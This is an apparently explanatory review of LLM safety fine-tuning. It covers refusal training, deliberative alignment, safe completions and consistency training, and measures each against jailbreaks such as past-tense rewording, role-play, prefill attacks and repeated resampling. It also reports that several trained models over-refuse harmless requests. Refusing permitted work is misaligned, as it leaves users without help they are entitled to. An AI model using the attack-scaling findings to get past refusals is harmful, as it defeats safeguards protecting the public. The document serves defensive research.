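This fine-tuning taught the model to refuse a kind of wording that its earlier training had apparently missed, but left all the earlier demonstrations in place. The new refusals may have outweighed earlier demonstrations that answered historical questions about the same harms, or, if there were none, filled a gap in the training. The attack success rate would fall in both cases, so we can't tell from the result which problem the model had.

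The new refusals could contradict any earlier demonstrations that answered harmless questions about history. A model trained to refuse hundreds of past-tense questions may start refusing those harmless ones too. The questions in the over-refusal test matched the harmful requests in topic but not in tense, so the test may have missed the harmless questions most likely to be refused.

### Written rules

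If annotators disagree because their instructions leave cases open, a more detailed written policy should bring their labels closer together. For OpenAI's rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues divided a policy into separate clauses and used the same clauses to score every response during reinforcement learning. But consistent scoring doesn't guarantee that the trained model will treat the same request the same way every time.

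Deliberative alignment applies a written policy to the demonstrations. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. A reasoning model receives a request, the written specification for that request's safety category, and an instruction to consult the specification. It then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the specification, filters out unsafe answers. The demonstration includes the request, reasoning and answer but not the specification, so the trained model has to learn to apply the policy from memory. The model is then trained further with reinforcement learning.

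Every demonstration thus follows the same document, which should remove most of the disagreement caused by annotators' individual values. Rewording can still get past the model's refusals, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two early o1 models, whose reasoning OpenAI had trained on its usage policies. With twenty past-tense attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 84 percent of requests to o1-mini and 78 percent to o1-preview, about the same as for GPT-4o. Many of the answers were less specific and would have been less useful to an attacker, so the training may have reduced the harm more than these rates suggest. In the successful cases, the possibility of harm often appeared in summaries of the models' reasoning, but the models still answered because the question was historical.

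A clear rule can cause a model's answers to depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, citing the policy in its reasoning. If a policy requires annotators to judge the user's intent, they can follow it perfectly and still write demonstrations that give information under one wording and withhold it under another. Removing this kind of inconsistency would require changing the policy, because better agreement between annotators would not fix it.

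### The cost of consistent refusals

If a policy wrongly treats all questions about the past as harmless, a model that follows it consistently will answer a harmful one on the first try. Consistency can still reduce the success of repeated attacks, even if the model makes just as many mistakes. If a model answers each of 20 harmful requests 5 percent of the time, an attacker who tries each one 100 times can expect to get answers to 99.4 percent of them. If it always answers one of the 20 and always refuses the rest, the success rate stays at 5 percent however often the attacker tries. But anyone who makes that one request then gets an answer, including people who would have asked only once.

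Developers can avoid that risk by training a model to refuse everything near the boundary, but it will then also refuse some harmless requests from ordinary users. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models to refuse harmful requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The table gives results before and after training, in percent, with ranges covering different ways of choosing the training requests.

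| Measure | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success on WildJailbreak | 11.5 → 2.1–3.1 | 20.1 → 0.9–1.1 |
| Refusal of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | 20–22 → 74–84 | 14–22 → 90–94 |
| Refusal of plain harmless requests | 4.5 → 32–36 | 5.1 → 44–55 |

The 3B model became almost impossible to jailbreak on this test, but it also refused about half of the plain harmless requests. Choosing different training requests made little difference. The study attributes the over-refusal to the jailbreak-style data, not to fine-tuning in general.

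Lu and colleagues explain why the two kinds of refusal rise together. They found that K, their measure of how strongly training on one request affects another, stayed high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Training a model to refuse one kind therefore makes it more likely to refuse both. Ordinary safety training led their three models to refuse more than 20 percent of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

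### Teaching the difference

Lu and colleagues try to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous before teaching the model to refuse. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. It adjusts the earlier layers of the network so that the representations of the two groups move apart and those within each group move together. Pairs that are harder to separate have more influence on this training. The model then goes through standard SFT with refusals. Because the two groups' representations are now less similar, the refusals should spread less to harmless requests.

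The study reports less over-refusal while preserving the benefits of safety training. XSTest, one of its five over-refusal tests, deserves little weight because it also supplied the 250 harmless requests used in the first stage. In principle, the method could also help against jailbreaks. If harmful requests are less similar to harmless ones, ordinary helpful demonstrations should raise the chance of a harmful answer by less. The study generated its responses without random sampling, so it can't show whether resampling attacks became harder.

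Another approach has the model explain its decision before refusing. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary demonstrations and 200 refusals. In one version of the data, a short reflection on the request came before each refusal. Llama 2 70B answered 64 percent of harmless XSTest questions after training with plain refusals and 96 percent after training with reflections written by GPT-4. It complied with none of the harmful XSTest questions in either case.

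Reflections that the base models wrote themselves helped less, and safety sometimes fell. Gemma 2 9B complied with 4 percent of harmful XSTest questions with plain refusals, 5 percent with GPT-4's reflections and 7 percent with its own.

The order of the reasons and the refusal seems to matter. When Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal from the beginning of each demonstration to the end, the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered rose from 39 to 60 percent. Compliance on their two sets of harmful requests stayed at 4 percent or less. Among models trained on reasons alone, those whose reasons named the requested action answered 80 percent of the harmless questions, compared with 66 percent for those with generic reasons, but they also complied with slightly more harmful requests.

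Reflection could help against repeated attacks by giving the model a chance to notice that two wordings ask for the same thing. It could also hurt, because the reflection is itself randomly sampled, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in some reasoning models the course of the reasoning largely determined whether the model refused. Si and colleagues did not test whether the model makes the same decision when it writes a new reflection.

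Reducing over-refusal doesn't have to make jailbreaks easier. *FalseReject* (2025) fine-tuned models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, then tested the models with several attacks on 200 harmful requests. Attack success rates were slightly lower than before fine-tuning or about the same.

### Limiting the content instead of refusing

All these methods keep the choice between answering and refusing. OpenAI's safe completions, which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, largely replace that choice with limits on what an answer may contain. Yuan and colleagues changed both stages of deliberative alignment. In SFT, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and its reward is

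r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. But a more detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would have a reward of 0.7, higher than the overview's, so the formula doesn't rule out every violation. The result depends largely on how much borderline content lowers the safety score.

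The policy's test also changed, from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. This could settle cases like the question about household cleaners. Annotators might still disagree about how much detail is too much, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how often annotators agree under the new policy. The wording of a request also still matters somewhat, because the model should refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

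To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They generated four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completions was safer on requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

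Human reviewers then compared the two versions on 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, compared with 87 percent for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other response more helpful in 30 percent. This controlled comparison is better evidence for the method than the larger gains from o3 to GPT-5, because those two models differ in many other ways.

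Safe completions might help most by making the remaining failures less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. If both models gave unsafe responses equally often and attempts were independent, an attacker would need about three times as many attempts to get a response that harmful from GPT-5.

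That estimate comes from ordinary requests, not from a repeated attack. Yuan and colleagues had four responses to each of 9,000 requests, so they could have counted how many requests received at least one unsafe answer. Because their main comparison averages over responses instead, it doesn't show whether safe completions make the model more consistent from one attempt to the next.

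## Does training a model to answer every version alike work better?

Better demonstrations, written rules and safe completions all change what a model learns to say to a given request. Consistency training instead relies on the model already handling the plain request well, and trains it to respond the same way when the wording changes. If this worked perfectly, an attacker who reworded a refused request would be refused again.

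### How the training works

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the idea in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both start with a plain harmful request x that the model refuses and an altered request x̃ that adds text to x, such as a role-play scene.

For the output-level version, the researchers record the model's own response y to the plain request. They then train the model to give y in response to the altered request, by minimising

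−Σ log P(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This is the ordinary SFT loss, except that the target is the response to a different wording of the request. The method is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) because earlier researchers developed it to stop irrelevant hints from biasing a model's reasoning.

The activation-level version, activation consistency training (ACT), compares what happens inside the network before any response begins. Let h(x) be the numbers that a given layer passes on at a given token. ACT minimises the average, over layers and tokens, of

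‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model as it was before this training and stays fixed. Early attempts to match the states at every token made the training unstable, so the comparison covers only the stretch of text with which both requests end.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching internal states could work. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and overwrote the model's internal states with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without the overwriting.

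### Effects on jailbreaks and harmless requests

The training requests came from HarmBench. The researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. The table gives, as percentages, the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered. These harmless requests are written in the style of jailbreaks.

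| Model | Jailbreaks: before | BCT | ACT | Harmless answered: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 | 97.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

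BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The increase was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from refusing about one in 50 of these requests to more than one in four. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this to how they chose the final model, since some other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to the training data. ACT seems to cause less over-refusal, although the share of harmless XSTest questions that Gemini answered fell from 89.5 to 81.4 percent after this training. With only 86 questions, that fall could be chance.

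BCT gave less complete protection on a second test of jailbreak attempts from WildGuardTest. Between 8.4 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 20.3 percent (Gemma 3 4B) of those attempts still succeeded.

### Why the model supplies its own targets

If a developer trains a model on a fixed set of written responses and later changes its policy, the responses will still teach the old policy. Imitating them may also make the model worse if they came from a weaker one. Training on responses the model has just produced avoids both problems.

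The evidence for the second advantage is mixed. Irpan and colleagues also trained three of the models on refusals written by the previous generation of model. With these older targets, Gemma 3 4B was much safer than with its own (3.9 percent jailbreak success instead of 33.7) but answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak requests (81.9 percent instead of 92.4). Gemini 2.5 Flash was less safe with the older targets but answered more of the harmless requests. Scores on a general knowledge test were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with the older targets.

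Using the model's own responses as targets also removes one source of contradiction, because a plain request and its altered version share the same target. But if the model refuses one plain request and answers an equivalent one, that contradiction remains, and consistency training copies each decision to that request's altered versions.

If a model wrongly answers a plain request, consistency training will also teach it to answer every other version of that request. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe. They guarded against this by filtering out any request that the model hadn't refused. Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misbehaviour.

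Sampling is random, so if the model answers a plain request with probability p, a share p of the recorded responses would be harmful without a filter. SFT on those responses would teach the model to answer the altered version with the same probability. Without the filter, then, consistency training can bring the altered versions down to the plain request's p, but no lower. The filter makes every target a refusal, so the procedure amounts to refusal training on altered requests, with the model writing the refusals.

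### Correcting the model's own attempts

BCT shows the model a finished response to copy and never corrects what the model would have written itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, propose a method that does, called OPCT. It uses two copies of the model. The copy in training receives the altered request and writes a response. The other copy, which never changes, scores each token of that response as if it were replying to the plain request. The penalty for token t is

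δₜ = log P(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where P₀ is the probability from the fixed copy. The fixed copy would almost certainly have refused the plain request, so it gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, and the penalty is large.

In theory, OPCT suits the problem of rare harmful answers. Suppose the fixed copy complies with the plain request once in 1,000 attempts, and the copy in training complies with the altered one 5 percent of the time. BCT's average loss is then 0.046 above its minimum and OPCT's is 0.148 above, so OPCT penalizes the same unwanted compliance about three times as much.

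But OPCT can only penalise harmful answers that the model gives during training. Qwen3 8B wrote eight responses to each of 100 altered requests in each of 12 rounds, or 9,600 in total. A harmful answer that it gives once in a million responses would probably not appear among them. Han and colleagues sampled this model at temperature 1.5, which makes unlikely responses more common and should help somewhat.

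The training set had 100 HarmBench requests, each with one altered version, and the test used 100 other HarmBench requests. The altered versions in both sets used the same general style of jailbreak, based on role play and invented scenarios. Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts at each of 83 requests and revised its wording after each reply. An attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives success rates in percent.

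| Model | Fixed attack: no defence | BCT | OPCT | Adaptive attack: no defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BCT and OPCT look about equally good against the fixed attack, but their results differ against the adaptive attack on both Qwen models. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this gap. BCT's average attack success rate is 9.6 percent in the detailed results, which this report uses, but the abstract implies about 13 percent and the main text gives 5 percent. OPCT does better than BCT in all three versions.

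BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the training cut the model's accuracy from 62.6 to 3.5 percent on a set of hard science questions and from 90.6 to 6.8 percent on mathematics problems. After OPCT, the same model scored 57.6 and 88.4 percent. OPCT did more damage to Qwen3 8B, which fell from 57.1 to 37.9 percent on the science questions and from 80.8 to 59.2 percent on mathematics. Those drops are hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title. Han and colleagues also trained BCT at ten times the learning rate they used for OPCT, which makes the two methods harder to compare. At a lower rate, BCT might have done less damage, but it might also have stopped fewer attacks.

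### Matching other parts of the network

ACT compares the main stream of information passed between layers. Each layer adds to this stream in two steps. The attention step determines which earlier tokens to draw on, and the MLP step then transforms the information at each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep either the attention step or the MLP step the same for plain and altered requests, and compared the results with BCT.

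For jailbreaks, they started with 400 harmful requests, each with four altered versions. A filter like that of Irpan and colleagues left 65 to 175 requests, depending on the model. They then tested five open models on 100 requests from each of three sets. The table gives the average jailbreak success rate in percent.

| Training | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak (requests not used in training) |
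|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 23 | 23 |
| BCT | 36 | 23 | 25 |
| MLP consistency | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| Attention consistency | 27 | 16 | 25 |

Only attention consistency helped on average, and only on two of the three sets. Qwen3 4B refused almost everything before training, but attention consistency raised the success rate of jailbreaks on it from 6 to 27 percent on ClearHarm and from 2 to 22 percent on JailbreakBench. Across the five models, success rates on ClearHarm ranged from 6 to 51 percent before training and from 23 to 31 percent after. The training seems to have pulled the models towards a similar middling rate, which made the weakest ones safer but Qwen3 4B easier to jailbreak.

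The paper also contains two errors that weaken its evidence. It lists jailbreak results for ACT that are identical to BCT's, but elsewhere says that ACT wasn't tested on jailbreaks. It also reports that training one model to stay calm under repeated rejection raised jailbreak success from 49 to 87 percent, but an appendix gives the same numbers as refusal rates, which would mean the model became safer.

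### Where the studies disagree

BCT's results varied widely across the three studies. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm from 76.4 to 11.0 percent, but Gautam and colleagues measured 49 percent before training and 51 percent after. Han and colleagues found that it stopped nearly every fixed attack on the models they tested.

A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues used only 100 requests, though they tested on the same style of jailbreak that they trained on. It seems more likely that Gautam and colleagues didn't train hard enough with BCT. They also used it against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and it barely changed how much a user's wrong suggestion swayed Gemma 3 4B. Irpan and colleagues used BCT on the same model and raised the share of questions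 on which it avoided the user's wrong answer from 62.1 to 74.0 percent. They also tried several learning rates for each method and kept the best result.

Whether to match outputs or internal states is therefore still an open question. BCT did better than ACT in the one study that clearly tested both on jailbreaks. Attention consistency did better than BCT, but the version of BCT it was compared with barely worked.

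One result from Gautam and colleagues does favour training on outputs, and training length doesn't explain it. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer, which the model then continues. Those words come after the request, and a language model processes each token using only earlier ones, so its internal states for the request are the same with or without them. Methods that match those states therefore have nothing to correct. BCT, which trains on outputs, can still act on the tokens that follow. In a test of 50 harmful requests, it eliminated the extra compliance caused by the supplied words, which had been 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36 on Gemma 3 27B. The training also included a small number of ordinary refusals, which may have helped.

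This matters for resampling because a randomly drawn bad opening puts the model in much the same position as a supplied one.

### Do these results apply to resampling?

None of the three studies sent an identical request repeatedly, and none plotted jailbreak success against the number of attempts. They mostly counted how many altered requests succeeded when the model answered each one once.

Irpan and colleagues tested 1,068 altered versions of ClearHarm's 179 requests, or about six per request. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2.9 percent of the versions, which is about 31. If those 31 came from different requests, an attacker who tried all six versions of each request would have succeeded on about 17 percent of the requests. If they came from as few requests as possible, the figure would be about 3 percent. The researchers had the data to calculate the actual figure but reported only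 the average across versions.

The adaptive test by Han and colleagues comes closest to a repeated attack, with up to 40 attempts per request. OPCT's results are encouraging, but the attacker revised its wording each time and the defended model ran at temperature 0, so the test gives little evidence of how often random sampling would produce a harmful answer. Even if the attack failed on all 83 requests, its true success rate could still be about 4 percent.

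It is also unclear whether the training works on new kinds of alteration. Irpan and colleagues reported only combined results for jailbreaks used in training and jailbreaks that weren't. Han and colleagues used one style throughout, and their adaptive attacker started from examples of that style. None of the studies tested simple paraphrases or random spelling changes.

Earlier results suggest the limit of what consistency could achieve. If a model treated every version of a request the same as the plain one, best-of-N jailbreaking would work no better than repeating the plain request. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, perturbed attempts succeeded on far more requests than the same number of plain ones. Perfect consistency would have eliminated that difference, which accounts for most of the attack's success. It would not have prevented the remaining successes, which occur because the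 model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same plain request. The copyright requests that Larsen found so unstable have no settled response for the other versions to match.

BCT might reduce that inconsistency as a side effect. Irpan and colleagues suggest that it makes responses less varied because it trains the model on particular words, while ACT left more variety. Less varied responses would make resampling less productive, but they based this suggestion on reading the responses rather than measuring their variety.

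### Does robustness carry over to random changes?

The best available evidence on random perturbations comes from adversarial training, an older relative of consistency training. Developers search for altered requests that defeat the model and train it to refuse them. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* tested an open model that had been trained this way to resist one kind of automatically generated text. With 25 attempts per request, the model was safer against random changes than the version without this training. The protection carried over only partly, extending to some random text that differed from the text used in training and weakening for other random text.

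The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that contained similar random text, often using the exact refusal sentence from its training. It had apparently learned to treat the random text itself as a reason to refuse. The study suggests adding altered harmless requests to the training data.

Consistency training on harmful requests alone has the same weakness. A model can meet the objective by ignoring the alteration, which is the aim, or by refusing whatever looks altered. Both score equally well on the training data. After consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer harmless requests written like jailbreaks, as one would expect if it had partly learned to refuse whatever looks altered. Training the model to answer both harmless requests and altered versions of them would penalise that shortcut.

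### Lowering the curve or changing its slope

A success rate at a single number of attempts also can't show how a defence will hold up against a more persistent attacker. When the remaining share of requests follows a power law,

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−b),

a defence can act on C or on b. Suppose it divides every request's p by 10. For small p, ten attempts now achieve what one did before, so the remaining share becomes C × (N/10)^(−b). The curve of success against N is lower, but its exponent hasn't changed, and an attacker can undo the defence completely by making ten times as many attempts.

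To reduce the exponent b, a defence has to help most on requests where the model is already fairly safe. Squaring every p, for example, would halve b. A p of 0.1 would fall tenfold, to 0.01, while a p of 0.001 would fall a thousandfold, to one in a million, so far more requests would have a p close to zero.

The table compares the two defences when C is 1 and b starts at 0.4. The power law is only rough for small N, so the first column of results is approximate.

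| Defence | Attempts for ASR of 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 316 | 100,000 |
| Every p divided by 10 | 57 | 3,162 | 1 million |
| Exponent halved | 32 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Dividing every p by 10 is the better defence here against an attacker who gives up after a few dozen attempts, but halving the exponent is far better against one who keeps trying. A test with 25 attempts per request would make the first defence look better and wouldn't show the second's advantage against persistent attackers.

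Circuit breakers, which interrupt harmful processing inside the model, may both lower the curve and change its slope. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, circuit breakers cut the success rate of random changes on Mistral 7B by an average of 55.9 percentage points. The effect on Llama 3 8B was much smaller, probably because that model already had safety training. Those figures all come from 25 attempts, so they can't show a change in slope. Hughes and colleagues tested up to 10,000 attempts, and in a discussion of their paper, a member of the team said that circuit breaking had lowered the curve and changed its slope a little.

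The order in which requests gave way supports the same conclusion. The ranking of requests by difficulty on the model with circuit breakers matched the rankings on other models unusually poorly. Dividing every p by the same number can't explain this, because it would leave the order unchanged, so the defence evidently protected some requests much more than others. That alone doesn't prove the slope changed.

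Nobody has published the equivalent curves for consistency training. If the training worked perfectly, the curve for perturbed requests would match the curve for plain repetition, and its slope would depend on how p varies between plain requests. A useful test would be to attack a model before and after training, at several values of N, with requests and alterations not used in training.

### Can any defence be complete?

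Vassilev (2026) offers a proof that any finite set of guardrails can be bypassed. If the proof is correct, adding more examples, filters or rules will never produce a model that nobody can jailbreak.

The proof shows that a successful attack exists, but not how hard it is to find. It applies equally to a model that fails once in 20 attempts and one that fails once in a billion, although only the first is of much use to an attacker. Vassilev therefore says defenders should aim to make attacks take more resources than they are worth.

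By that standard, a defence that only lowers the curve may not be enough. Hughes and colleagues spent about $9 on 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o, so if every p had been ten times smaller, the same result would have cost about $90. In the example with the halved exponent, succeeding on 90 percent of requests costs 316 times as much.
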